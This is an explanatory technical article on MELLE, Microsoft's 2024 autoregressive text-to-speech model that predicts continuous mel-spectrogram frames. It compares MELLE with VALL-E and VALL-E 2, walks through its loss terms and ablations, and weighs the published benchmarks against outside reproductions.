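# MELLE: Microsoft's 2024 model for speaking text in a voice heard once

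## What is MELLE, and what was it meant to fix?

MELLE is a text-to-speech model that uses a few seconds of a person's recorded speech to produce audio of any given text in that person's voice. Researchers at Microsoft and the Chinese University of Hong Kong described it in a preprint, *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (July 2024). Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. Microsoft did not release the model. On a demonstration page, *VALL-E Family*, the company offers audio samples and says it has no plans to build MELLE into a product or widen access.

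Seven of the MELLE paper's twelve authors had also co-written the papers on VALL-E, Microsoft's voice-copying model of January 2023, and its successor, VALL-E 2. MELLE keeps most of VALL-E's approach but doesn't turn speech into a string of discrete codes before modelling it. How a computer stores speech helps explain why VALL-E used these codes and why some of the same people later wanted to drop them.

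### Two ways to shrink a recording

A digital recording is a list of numbers that measure the sound wave at successive instants. At 16,000 measurements a second, ten seconds of speech takes 160,000 numbers. Predicting them one at a time is slow, so most text-to-speech systems predict something more compact and use a separate program to rebuild the sound from it.

For years the usual compact form was the mel-spectrogram, which uses a fixed formula to represent sound as energy over time in a set of frequency bands. In MELLE's case, the formula takes a window of 1,024 measurements (64 milliseconds), calculates the energy at each frequency, pools the results into 80 bands and takes logarithms. It repeats this every 16 milliseconds, producing 62.5 frames a second, each made of 80 real numbers. The bands follow human hearing, with finer divisions at low frequencies. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017)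 explain in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* that this suits speech because low-frequency detail is critical for intelligibility, while the high frequencies consist largely of hisses and bursts of noise that need less precision.

A mel-spectrogram discards the phase of the wave (where each frequency is in its cycle) and blurs together the frequencies within a band, so no formula can turn it back into the original sound. Instead, a separate model called a vocoder, trained on many recordings, produces the sound that most plausibly goes with a given mel-spectrogram.

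A neural codec is another way to make audio compact. It is a neural network that compresses audio into discrete codes and rebuilds the audio from them, much as an MP3 encoder and player do with hand-written rules. VALL-E uses EnCodec, a codec from Meta designed for sending audio over networks (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022, *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*). Its encoder turns each second of sound into 75 lists of real numbers. In the next step, vector quantization, EnCodec compares each list with the entries of a fixed codebook and keeps only the index of the nearest one. A single pick from 1,024 entries is a crude approximation, so EnCodec subtracts the chosen entry from the original list and quantizes the remainder with a second codebook, then the remainder of that with a third, and so on. VALL-E uses eight codebooks, which produce eight layers of codes. The first layer carries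 most of the information, and the later ones add progressively finer detail. To rebuild the sound, EnCodec adds up the eight chosen entries and passes the sum through its decoder.

VALL-E's codec therefore turns ten seconds of speech into 750 time steps of 8 codes each. That makes 6,000 whole numbers, each with 1,024 possible values, or about 60,000 bits in all. MELLE represents the same ten seconds as 625 frames of 80 real numbers each, or 50,000 real numbers. The mel-spectrogram can hold much more information, and it very likely preserves somewhat more.

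### What VALL-E did with the codes

Discrete codes are attractive because they resemble text. A language model predicts the next word from a fixed vocabulary, and a codebook of 1,024 entries can serve as that vocabulary. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this similarity to apply the methods behind large language models to speech. They trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, while earlier systems had used at most hundreds of hours.

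The aim was zero-shot text-to-speech: speaking a text in the voice of a person absent from the training data, from one short recording and no further training. The short recording, with its transcript, is the speech prompt. VALL-E treats the task as continuing a recording that has already begun, in these steps:

1. The system converts the prompt's transcript and the new text into phonemes (the basic sounds of the language) and joins them into one sequence. EnCodec turns the recording, typically three seconds long, into codes.
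2. A first model takes the phonemes and the first layer of the prompt's codes, and assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible next codes. The system draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model predicts an end marker. This is autoregressive generation: one step at a time, each depending on those before it.
3. A second model fills in the remaining seven layers. It predicts layer two for the whole utterance at once, then layer three from the first two, and so on for seven passes, taking the most probable code each time. It also has all eight layers of the prompt to work from.
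4. EnCodec's decoder converts the finished grid of codes into sound.

The work is divided this way because people speak at different speeds, so nobody knows in advance how long the output should be. A step-by-step model can settle the length as it generates the first layer, and the rest can then be done in parallel. Wang and colleagues drew codes at random because the model could fall into an endless loop when they searched for the most probable sequence instead. They reported that some words still came out unclear, went missing or appeared twice. They also listed the use of two models as an issue and suggested a single large one as a promising direction.

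Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented VALL-E 2 in *VALL-E 2* in June 2024, a month before MELLE. It kept VALL-E's two models but changed how the first one generates codes. The main change was repetition-aware sampling. The system first draws a code by nucleus sampling, which limits the draw to the most probable codes, those whose probabilities together reach a chosen threshold. If that code makes up more than a tenth of the last ten codes, the system discards it and draws again from the full range. Sampling therefore becomes more random only when the output risks getting stuck on a repeated code. In a test that used another utterance by the same speaker as the prompt, the word error rate (the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output) was 1.5%, compared with 3.1% for a VALL-E retrained on the same data.

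The other change was to let the first model predict codes in groups of two, four or eight consecutive codes per step, which shortens the sequence. Predicting codes in pairs reduces ten seconds of speech from 750 steps to 375. The word error rate stayed at 1.5% with pairs but rose to 4.2% with groups of eight.

### The case against discrete codes

Meng and colleagues made three complaints about this family of models. Codecs are built for compression, so they lose fidelity. Random sampling of codes can produce long silences or persistent noise. The approach also needs two models when one should be enough.

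The paper's own figures allow a direct test of the first. Meng and colleagues converted real recordings into each representation and back into sound, without using a language model, and measured what had changed. Speaker similarity is a speaker-recognition model's score for how close two recordings are, and higher is better. Real speech scores well below 1 because no one sounds identical from one moment to the next. The continuation task compares the rest of an utterance with its first three seconds, and the cross-sentence task compares two separate utterances by the same person. The word error rates come from the second of two speech recognisers the team used.

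| Real recordings, after conversion | Similarity, continuation | Similarity, cross-sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.779 | 2.15% |
| Through a mel-spectrogram | 0.617 | 0.732 | 2.24% |
| Through EnCodec, 8 codebooks | 0.593 | 0.710 | 2.33% |

Meng and colleagues read these numbers as confirming their hypothesis. The gap is in the direction they predicted on every measure, but it is small. On the continuation task, similarity falls by 0.051 with the mel-spectrogram and by 0.075 with the codec, so about two thirds of the codec's loss also occurs without any codes.

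The remaining 0.024 also depends partly on the decoders, since each row measures a representation together with the network that turns it back into sound. For the mel-spectrogram, this was HiFi-GAN, an open-source vocoder trained on 585 hours of speech, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger vocoder might improve MELLE's output. Chen and colleagues paired EnCodec's codes with a different decoder, Vocos, and report 0.715 for codec reconstruction on the cross-sentence comparison, with the same 0.779 for real speech. That narrows the gap between the codec and the mel-spectrogram on that task from 0.022 to 0.017. Their continuation figures are not comparable because they scored the whole utterance, including the prompt. Wang and colleagues note that using sixteen codebooks instead of eight would improve reconstruction but double the number of codes to predict.

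The outside source that Meng and colleagues cite on fidelity gives only mild support. *Discrete Audio Representation as an Alternative to Mel-Spectrograms* (Puvvada, Koluguri and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained to recognise speech and speakers from codec output performed, on average, within 1% of models trained on mel-spectrograms. It also found that the codec it examined weakened high frequencies. But the study tested recognition, which is a different task from generating speech.

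The second complaint is stronger, though it needs restating. It relies on *ELLA-V*, in which Song, Chen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt VALL-E and varied how much randomness the sampling allowed. They counted a case as infinite silence when generation ran past twice the length of the original recording. This never happened with fully random sampling, which VALL-E uses. When the system always took the most probable code, it happened 87% of the time, and the word error rate rose from about 5% to 49%. Even a mild restriction, to the codes making up 95% of the probability, produced infinite silence in 19% of cases.

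So too little randomness causes the silences. This fits well with Meng and colleagues' explanation that neighbouring codes resemble each other far more than neighbouring words do. If the likeliest next code is usually a repeat of the last one, a system that favours likely codes will keep repeating it. Restricting the choice of codes therefore makes loops more likely, but leaving it open lets in improbable codes that garble words. Repetition-aware sampling addresses this problem fairly directly, and effectively by Chen and colleagues' results, so the complaint is much stronger against VALL-E than against VALL-E 2.

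The third complaint describes VALL-E accurately, and VALL-E's developers had already conceded it. The two models have the same architecture, with twelve layers each, so the second roughly doubles the storage. It adds less to the running time, since it needs only seven passes on top of the first model's 750 steps. MELLE needs no second model because a single frame already holds everything the vocoder requires. Both approaches still need a separate network at the end to produce the sound.

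Together, the complaints are a stronger argument for a simpler system than for better sound. A model that predicted mel-spectrogram frames directly would eliminate the codebooks, the layers and the second model, and might sound slightly better.

### An old target in a new kind of model

Earlier systems had also predicted mel-spectrogram frames. *Tacotron*, by Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues at Google (2017), predicted frames with 80 bands and produced several per step to save time, as MELLE can. *Neural Speech Synthesis with Transformer Network*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2018; published at a conference in 2019), replaced Tacotron's recurrent network with a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Shujie Liu, Yanqing Liu and Sheng Zhao worked on this system, known as TransformerTTS, and later on MELLE. Tacotron and TransformerTTS each learned a single professional voice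 from about 25 hours of recordings, and neither could copy a stranger's. Both used an encoder-decoder design, in which one network processes the text and another produces the speech.

VALL-E had changed the representation, the training objective, the architecture and the amount of data all at once. MELLE reverses the first two changes and keeps the others. It is a decoder-only language model, meaning that one network handles text and speech as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. Meng and colleagues trained it on some 50,000 hours of audiobooks from 6,736 speakers. At each step it predicts a continuous token, which is a list of real numbers instead of a code from a vocabulary. If that works, the ability to copy an unfamiliar voice came from the scale and the prompting, and the codes were convenient but not necessary.

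Giving up the vocabulary creates two problems. The first is how to train the model. A model with 1,024 possible outputs gives each a probability, and training raises the probability of the correct one. That doesn't work for a frame of 80 real numbers, because its possible values can't be listed. The obvious substitute is regression, which penalises the distance between the predicted frame and the true one. But the same sentence can be spoken in many ways, and the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of them all, which may not sound like any of them. Shen and colleagues found that Tacotron 2, Tacotron's successor, predicted smoother and less detailed spectrograms than real ones, and they blamed the squared-error loss. They also tried having the network predict a probability distribution over frames, but it was harder to train and the speech sounded no better.

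The other problem is how to sample. VALL-E draws each code at random, so it can speak a sentence twice and stress different words. A regression model outputs a single frame instead of a distribution to sample from, and the VALL-E paper criticized mel-spectrogram systems for this limitation. Tacotron got some variation from dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. MELLE keeps dropout and adds latent sampling, in which the model predicts a Gaussian distribution at each step and draws from it. A new training term, the spectrogram flux loss, rewards the model for making frames differ from the ones before.

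## How does MELLE turn text and a short recording into speech?

Suppose someone gives MELLE a three-second recording with its transcript, and a new sentence that takes about ten seconds to say. The recording becomes about 188 frames. MELLE then predicts roughly 620 more, one after another, before a vocoder turns them into sound.

### From prompt to waveform

MELLE joins the prompt's transcript to the new sentence, then uses byte-pair encoding to split the text into common words and word fragments. It learns pronunciation from spelling during training, whereas VALL-E needs another program to convert the spelling to phonemes first. A lookup table turns each word or fragment into 1,024 numbers, the width of the Transformer that comes next.

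The pre-net, a three-layer network, brings the prompt's frames to the same width by expanding each from 80 numbers to 1,024. It has a dropout rate of one half. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, but MELLE keeps it on during generation, so the same prompt enters the Transformer in a different form each time.

The Transformer has 12 blocks with 16 attention heads each, the same size as each of VALL-E's two models. It takes in the text, then the prompt's frames, then the frames MELLE has produced so far. It outputs a state, a list of 1,024 numbers that the rest of the system uses to produce the next frame. No component identifies the speaker. Each training recording has one reader throughout, so a model that has learned to continue recordings also continues the voice in the prompt.

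Latent sampling comes next. From the state, a linear layer computes a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance σ² for each of the 80 frequency bands. MELLE then draws a latent, an intermediate list of 80 numbers, by the formula

z = μ + σ·ε

where ε is a fresh random number for each band, from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. This way of writing the draw puts all the randomness into ε. Training can therefore still calculate how a small change in μ or σ would have changed the result.

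MELLE draws each band independently, although neighbouring bands in real speech tend to rise and fall together. Modelling these links directly would take 3,240 variance parameters per frame instead of 80. Drawing the bands independently leaves noise in the latent that a real frame would not contain. Another three-layer network takes in all 80 bands at once, computes a correction and adds it to the latent to produce the frame. Microsoft has not published MELLE's code, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model to compare it with their own. In *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers*, they describe the correction network as a denoiser.

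The finished frame goes back through the pre-net, and the cycle repeats. At every step a separate linear layer uses the Transformer's state to estimate whether the speech has ended. MELLE needs this layer because it has no vocabulary of codes, so it can't signal the end with a special code as VALL-E can.

After generation stops, a post-net refines the whole spectrogram. It has five convolutional blocks, each of which combines five neighbouring frames, and it adds its output to the spectrogram as a correction. Unlike the Transformer, it can use later frames to improve earlier ones. The HiFi-GAN vocoder then turns the refined spectrogram into sound. A better vocoder for the same kind of spectrogram could replace HiFi-GAN without the rest of the system needing retraining.

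### What the training loss rewards

In training, MELLE predicts each frame of a real recording from the text and the true frames before it. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The training process adjusts the model to reduce a loss with four terms:

L = L_reg + λL_KL + βL_flux + γL_stop

**Regression.** Call the true frame y, the predicted frame y′, and the same frame after the post-net y″. For each band,

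L_reg = |y − y′| + (y − y′)² + |y − y″| + (y − y″)²

and the total runs over all bands and frames. This term makes the output accurate, both before and after refinement.

**KL divergence.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the Gaussian that MELLE predicts with a Gaussian that has a variance of one and is centred on the true frame. For each band,

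L_KL = ½(σ² + (μ − y)² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL term is zero when μ equals y and σ² equals one. Without it, the regression loss would tend to drive the variance to zero, because noise makes exact prediction harder, and latent sampling would then have little effect. The KL term prevents this because it contains −ln σ², which grows without limit as σ² approaches zero.

Meng and colleagues took the idea from the variational autoencoder, which normally centres its target on zero. The autoencoder computes its latent from the example it is trying to reproduce. It has no such example when it generates something new, so it draws the latent from a fixed Gaussian around zero, and training has to keep the latents close to that Gaussian. MELLE doesn't need this constraint because it computes μ and σ² from the text and the earlier frames, which are also available during generation. A target at zero would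 pull the mean of every frame towards the same value, whereas centring the target on the true frame makes μ a first estimate of that frame. Meng and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that speeds up learning.

An autoencoder's loss is justified as a bound on the probability of the data, but MELLE's loss lacks that justification. Yeh, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the objective ad hoc in *MELD*. Their reproduction of MELLE often produced long silences. *StreamMel* (2025) describes a later model for real-time speech that uses the same four loss terms, but it gives the KL target as a standard Gaussian, centred on zero. If that description is exact, the method can work with either that target or MELLE's.

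MELLE adds close to the same amount of random noise whatever the sentence. Meng and colleagues say it samples from distributions that are unique to each input, and the means do differ, but the KL term pulls every variance towards the same value. In their rebuilt MELLE, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation varied by only about 6% within an utterance and 1.2% between utterances. By contrast, when the same person read the same sentence repeatedly, the most variable frames had about three times the spread of the most stable ones. But when Zhang and colleagues freed the variance by replacing the KL term with an ordinary likelihood loss, the cross-sentence word error rate rose from 6.83% to 7.31%, in small models trained on 218 hours of speech.

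**Spectrogram flux.** This term compares the predicted mean with the previous true frame:

L_flux = −|μ − y_prev|

Because of the minus sign, a bigger difference lowers the loss. The loss includes this term because neighbouring frames are so alike. Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, measured a correlation of 0.944 between adjacent frames in 2,000 utterances, and a linear formula using only the previous frame accounted for about 93% of the variance. Their model uses 93.75 frames a second and MELLE uses 62.5, so MELLE's neighbouring frames are probably a little less alike.

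A model can therefore do well in training by nearly copying the last frame and making little use of the text. Teacher forcing limits the damage during training because it gives the model the true previous frame at every step. During generation, the model has only its own output to copy, so one silent frame can lead to another indefinitely. Guan and colleagues also warn that small errors in each frame can build up as the model feeds them back.

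**Stopping.** The last term is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. If p is the estimated probability that the speech ends at a given frame, and s is 1 at the true end and 0 elsewhere,

L_stop = −[100·s·ln p + (1 − s)·ln(1 − p)]

Each recording has only one stop frame, so a model that never predicted a stop would still be right on more than 99.8% of the frames in ten seconds of speech. Meng and colleagues therefore gave the stop frame a weight of 100, which raises its share of the total weight to about 14% for a recording of that length.

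For the terms as a whole, the researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 1. For stability, they kept λ at zero for the first 10,000 training steps, then raised it to 0.1.

### One band, with invented numbers

Suppose that MELLE predicts a mean of −2.0 and a variance of 0.5 for one band of one frame. Suppose also that the band's true value is −1.8 in this frame and was −2.1 in the previous frame.

The KL term is ½(0.5 + 0.04 − 1 + 0.693), or about 0.117. Most of that, 0.097, comes from the variance being below one, and 0.02 comes from the error in the mean. The flux term is −|−2.0 + 2.1| = −0.1. After weighting, the two terms contribute about 0.012 and −0.05.

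If the mean had been −2.2 instead, the flux term would still be −0.1, because −2.2 is as far from the previous value as −2.0 is. But the true value rose and this prediction falls, so its error is 0.4 instead of 0.2. The flux term rewards change in either direction, regardless of which is correct.

The KL term is too weak to make up for this. It pulls the mean back with a strength of 0.1 times the error, while the flux term pushes with a constant strength of 0.5, so the two would balance only when the mean was off by 5, which is a factor of 100,000 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The regression loss therefore has to keep the frame accurate. If the later networks passed a change in μ straight through, the regression loss's two squared parts alone would pull 40 times as hard as the weighted KL term and hold the error to about 0.12. The absolute-value parts would reduce it further. The later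 networks can also learn to undo an overshoot, because the flux term applies to μ and the regression loss applies to the finished frame.

### Data and hardware

Meng and colleagues trained MELLE on 50,000 hours of English audiobooks from Libriheavy, a collection of recordings from the LibriVox project. Training ran for 400,000 steps on 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Each step covered 480,000 frames, or just over two hours of speech, so the model went through the whole collection about 17 times.

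Before training, Microsoft's researchers used a speech detector to remove what they call abnormal silences from the recordings. A model trained on few long silences is less likely to produce them, so this step might account for part of MELLE's stability. As Yeh and colleagues point out, the paper includes no model trained without this step, so the size of its effect is unknown.

A smaller version, MELLE-limited, was trained on 8 GPUs with 960 hours of speech from 1,251 people, about a fiftieth of the speech used for the full model. In the cross-sentence test, where the model speaks a new sentence in the voice of another recording, its word error rate was 2.21%, against 1.47% for the full model. It kept most of the full model's ability to copy a voice, with a speaker similarity of 0.591 against 0.625. The smaller version also took phonemes as input and used smaller batches, so the differences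 in scores can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

### How much the two new devices contribute

To test latent sampling and the flux loss, Meng and colleagues trained versions of MELLE without one or both. When they removed latent sampling, they replaced it with a plain linear layer. They also ran the full model with sampling switched off only during generation. The table shows results for the cross-sentence test. The word error rates come from a Conformer speech recogniser, one of two the team used. For the last column, MELLE generated each sentence five times and the team kept the attempt with the fewest errors.

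| Latent sampling | Flux loss | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Word error rate, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 23.21% | 0.518 | 17.69% |
| Yes | No | 10.36% | 0.584 | 2.41% |
| No | Yes | 5.31% | 0.602 | 1.74% |
| In training only | Yes | 2.10% | 0.615 | 1.07% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.47% | 0.625 | 0.70% |

With neither latent sampling nor the flux loss, MELLE gets almost a quarter of the words wrong, so predicting mel-spectrogram frames with a large language model is not enough by itself. The flux loss helps more than latent sampling. This is also true in the continuation test, where the error rate is 6.41% with neither, 3.57% with latent sampling alone, 2.03% with the flux loss alone and 1.47% with both.

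Latent sampling reduces errors mostly through its effect on training. With the flux loss, training with sampling cuts the error rate from 5.31% to 2.10%, even when generation always uses the mean. Sampling during generation as well cuts it by only another 0.63 points. One plausible explanation is that the network after the sampling step learns to clean up noisy latents during training, so it also cleans up MELLE's own small mistakes before they feed into the next step.

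With latent sampling alone, taking the best of five attempts lowers the error rate from 10.36% to 2.41%, so most sentences that go wrong once come out well on another attempt. With neither device, the rate only drops to 17.69%, so many sentences fail on all five attempts. The versions without latent sampling must still vary between attempts, since otherwise five would be no better than one. This variation probably comes from the dropout in the pre-net.

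Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tested their own model, BELLE, which has MELLE's general design but samples differently. Removing sampling raised the cross-sentence error rate from 4.12% to 12.04%, while removing the flux loss raised it to 5.61%, measured with the same recogniser. They trained these versions on 218 hours of speech, two thirds of it synthetic. Sampling and the flux loss each helped in both studies, but which one matters more seems to depend on the model and the data.

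### Several frames per step

MELLE can also predict more than one frame per step, and the reduction factor r sets how many. At r = 2, it predicts two frames, or 160 numbers, per step instead of 80, which halves the number of steps. Meng and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of r up to 5 and measured how long some of them took to generate ten seconds of speech, averaged over ten runs.

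| Model | Steps | Time | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLE, r = 1 | about 620 | 5.49 s | 1.47% | 0.625 |
| MELLE, r = 2 | about 310 | 2.76 s | 1.50% | 0.608 |
| MELLE, r = 4 | about 155 | 1.40 s | 1.56% | 0.532 |

At r = 4 the words are almost as clear, but the voice sounds less like the prompt. At r = 5 similarity falls to 0.506, and the word error rate also starts to rise, to 1.96%. Pairs seem like a good tradeoff, since they halve the time and lower similarity by only 0.017. Groups of four save much less additional time and lower similarity far more.

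VALL-E took 7.32 seconds in the same test. Each step takes about 9 milliseconds in MELLE at every setting and just under 10 in VALL-E, so the time depends mainly on the number of steps. VALL-E needs 750 steps, and the extra steps account for about 1.3 of the 1.8 seconds that MELLE saves at r = 1. Dropping VALL-E's second model can explain at most the remaining half second or so.

The paper also lists 7.32 seconds for VALL-E 2, but that figure is based on one code group per step. If VALL-E 2 predicted its codes in pairs at the same speed per step, it would need a little under 4 seconds, which is faster than MELLE at r = 1 but slower than at r = 2.

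Meng and colleagues suggest recovering some of the lost similarity by generating several versions in parallel and keeping the one closest to the prompt's voice. With five attempts at r = 2, similarity rises to 0.647, above the 0.625 that the r = 1 model reaches in one attempt. At r = 4 it reaches only 0.571. These figures are upper limits, because the team chose the best attempt using the same similarity measure it reported.

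## Does MELLE beat VALL-E, and has the result held up?

MELLE beats the original VALL-E by a wide margin. MELLE and VALL-E 2 score close to the same on automatic measures, and they differ clearly on only one of three listener scores. Two outside teams have since rebuilt MELLE. Neither matched the published error rates, though one found that MELLE beats VALL-E when both are trained on the same recordings.

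### The tests and the scores

Meng and colleagues reused the test that Wang and colleagues set up for VALL-E. It consists of 2.2 hours of clips, each 4 to 10 seconds long, from LibriSpeech test-clean, a set of audiobook recordings by readers who do not appear in the training data. Each system either continues a clip from its first three seconds or speaks the clip's text in the reader's voice, copied from another of that reader's recordings (the cross-sentence task).

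Two speech recognisers, a Conformer and HuBERT-Large, transcribed the generated speech. The table gives the word error rates measured with HuBERT because only those are available for all four systems. The similarity scores compare the output with the original prompt. Meta's Voicebox model generates a whole utterance at once instead of step by step.

| | Word error rate, continuation | Word error rate, cross-sentence | Similarity, continuation | Similarity, cross-sentence |
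|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 2.15% | 2.15% | 0.668 | 0.779 |
| VALL-E | 3.8% | 5.9% | – | – |
| VALL-E 2 | 2.32% | 2.44% | 0.504 | 0.643 |
| Voicebox | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.593 | 0.662 |
| MELLE | 1.98% | 2.10% | 0.508 | 0.625 |

For the listening test, Meng and colleagues had at least 10 native English speakers rate each of 40 samples, one per reader. Listeners scored quality (MOS) and similarity to the prompt's voice (SMOS) from 1 to 5. They also compared each sample with the real recording of the same sentence, on a scale from −3 to 3 (CMOS). The test did not include Voicebox.

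| | Quality (MOS) | Likeness (SMOS) | Naturalness against the real recording (CMOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 4.29 ± 0.16 | 3.94 ± 0.25 | 0 |
| VALL-E | 3.18 ± 0.23 | 3.50 ± 0.25 | −0.912 |
| VALL-E 2 | 4.08 ± 0.18 | 3.88 ± 0.25 | −0.085 |
| MELLE | 4.20 ± 0.20 | 4.40 ± 0.22 | −0.032 |

### Word errors

The first version of the paper has two headline results for the continuation task, a word error rate 47.9% lower than VALL-E's and 8.1% lower than VALL-E 2's. The comparison with VALL-E uses the HuBERT recogniser (3.8% to 1.98%), while the comparison with VALL-E 2 uses the Conformer (1.6% to 1.47%). Using HuBERT for both would favour MELLE more, raising its lead over VALL-E 2 to 14.7%. But mixing recognisers obscures how much the result depends on which one is used. On the cross-sentence task, MELLE leads VALL-E 2 by 14% with HuBERT and by 2% with the Conformer, where its 1.47% is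 compared with a figure rounded to 1.5%.

The lead over VALL-E 2 is also small in absolute terms. At a normal reading speed, the 2.2 hours of test speech contain about 21,000 words. Measured with HuBERT, the gap between MELLE and VALL-E 2 on the continuation task is about 70 word errors, while the gap between MELLE and VALL-E on the cross-sentence task is about 800.

Some of that larger gap reflects VALL-E's training data, since when VALL-E 2's developers retrained VALL-E, it got 3.1%, apparently measured with the Conformer. MELLE's 1.47% is still less than half of that.

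On both tasks, both recognisers make fewer errors transcribing MELLE's speech than real speech, but people wouldn't necessarily find it clearer. Recognisers make mistakes on unusual pronunciations and hurried words, and a model trained on thousands of readers probably produces fewer of these than any one reader does. Once a system scores about as well as real speech, a further drop in the error rate is little evidence of better quality.

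The best-of-five results need similar care, because Meng and colleagues picked the best attempt separately for each measure. The recordings that gave the cross-sentence error rate of 0.70% may not be the ones that matched Voicebox's similarity score of 0.663, so a user who kept one attempt per sentence might not get both results.

### Likeness to the prompt

A similarity score depends on which recording is the reference. Researchers can compare the output with the original prompt, or with a version of the prompt reconstructed by the system's own codec or vocoder. The reconstructed prompt shares some of the output's distortions, which tends to raise the score.

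VALL-E's published speaker-similarity scores, 0.508 for continuation and 0.580 for cross-sentence, compare its speech with the reconstructed prompt. The ACL version of *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* lists them beside MELLE's scores against the original prompt, 0.508 and 0.625, so the two models appear tied on continuation. The first version reported the two measures separately and gave MELLE 0.539 and 0.664 against a reconstructed prompt. It also warned that scores against reconstructed prompts aren't comparable across systems that use different representations.

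The ACL table therefore probably understates MELLE's lead. VALL-E 2's scores fall by 0.025 and 0.035 on the two tasks when the reference changes from the reconstructed prompt to the original. If VALL-E's scores fell as much, they would be about 0.48 and 0.55, below MELLE's on both tasks.

VALL-E 2 scores higher than MELLE on cross-sentence similarity, 0.643 to 0.625. Meng and colleagues attribute this to bias in the speaker-recognition model. They report that the order reverses with another well-known model, ECAPA-TDNN, with 0.680 for MELLE and 0.662 for VALL-E 2. Both gaps are 0.018, so the automatic evidence on likeness is effectively a tie.

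Voicebox beats MELLE on similarity in both tasks, by 0.085 on continuation and 0.037 on cross-sentence. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to Voicebox's vocoder, which Meta trained on 60,000 hours of speech, compared with 585 hours for MELLE's. MELLE's vocoder lowers the similarity of real speech by 0.051 on continuation and 0.047 on cross-sentence, so a better vocoder might close the cross-sentence gap but probably not the continuation gap. Meng and colleagues also point out that Voicebox needs phonemes and their durations as input, while MELLE needs only ordinary text.

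### Is it as good as a person?

Meng and colleagues describe MELLE's speech as on par with human performance. Their most striking evidence is the score for likeness to the reader's voice, where MELLE gets 4.40 and the real reader gets 3.94. An imitation can't sound more like the reader than the reader does, so the score must measure something other than the speaker's identity.

The choice of prompt may explain this, because listeners compared each sample with the reader's preceding utterance. A real reader changes pace and tone from one sentence to the next, whereas MELLE continues in the manner of the prompt. In a listening test by Yeh and colleagues, the prompt was the first three seconds of the same utterance, and real speech scored 4.11 against 3.89 for their own model. They asked listeners to consider speaking style, emotion and audio quality as well as voice. So a high SMOS shows that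 MELLE imitates a particular clip closely, which is useful but doesn't make it better than a human reader.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much one person's repeated readings of the same text vary, and how much three outputs from each model vary for the same prompt. Higher scores mean more variety. People scored 46.7, MELLE 19.9 and VALL-E 17.4, with both models trained on the same data. By this measure, MELLE varies slightly more than VALL-E but less than half as much as people.

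The claim of equal naturalness rests on the CMOS of −0.032, which did not differ significantly from zero (p > 0.1). With 40 samples, this means only that the test found no difference. To show equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit. Meng and colleagues give no such range for CMOS. Their quality scores for MELLE and real speech differ by 0.09, with margins of about 0.2, which gives some idea of the uncertainty.

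The same uncertainty applies to the comparison with VALL-E 2. The margins for quality overlap, and the two models' CMOS results differ by only 0.053 on a scale six points wide. The margins for likeness don't overlap, so listeners did find MELLE closer to the prompt. MELLE-R2, which predicts two frames per step, has almost the same word error rates as MELLE but scored −0.252 for naturalness, worse than VALL-E 2. Either listeners notice faults that don't affect word error rates, or 40 samples are too few to rank systems this close together.

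In Zhang and colleagues' listening test, a rebuilt MELLE scored 4.02 for quality, and real speech scored 4.20. All of these tests used short sentences from English audiobooks, the same kind of material MELLE was trained on, so they don't measure how well it would handle conversation or long passages.

### What happened when others rebuilt it

Comparing published scores can't isolate the effect of dropping discrete codes, because VALL-E and MELLE also differ in their training data and how it was prepared. Meng and colleagues removed long silences from MELLE's training recordings but, as Yeh and colleagues note, didn't test a codec-based model trained with those silences removed.

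Zhang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They trained both models from scratch on the same 881 hours of speech, with long silences removed. Measured with HuBERT, MELLE's word error rate was 3.06% on continuation and 5.60% on cross-sentence, against 7.46% and 16.3% for VALL-E. Its similarity scores were also higher, at 0.406 and 0.538 against 0.340 and 0.452. VALL-E's cross-sentence error rate is almost three times its published figure, so a small training set may hurt it more than it hurts MELLE. Still, this is good evidence that MELLE's advantage doesn't depend on Microsoft's data or on trimming silences for only one of the models. Neither outside team retrained VALL-E 2.

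Yeh and colleagues had much less success. They rebuilt MELLE as a baseline for their own model, MELD, and trained it on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They tested only the continuation task, where MELLE had word error rates of 4.8% and 4.2%, measured with two speech recognisers, and often produced long silences. A plain model they trained to predict frames by regression, without sampling, scored 4.7% and 4.2%, so latent sampling made almost no difference to accuracy in their tests.

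Meng and colleagues' smaller model, MELLE-limited, had used the same 960 hours. The Conformer gave it 1.53% on continuation. Yeh and colleagues' second recogniser is probably the same one, since it gives real speech the same 1.6%. If so, the reproduction made almost three times as many errors. It also differed from the original in several ways:

| | MELLE-limited | Yeh and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
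| Text input | Phonemes | Words and word fragments |
| Long silences in training | Removed | Kept |
| Term against static frames | Absolute difference between the predicted mean and the previous true frame | Squared difference between successive predicted frames |
| Regression loss | Absolute and squared errors | Squared errors only |
| Frames per training step | About 80,000 | At most 50,000 |

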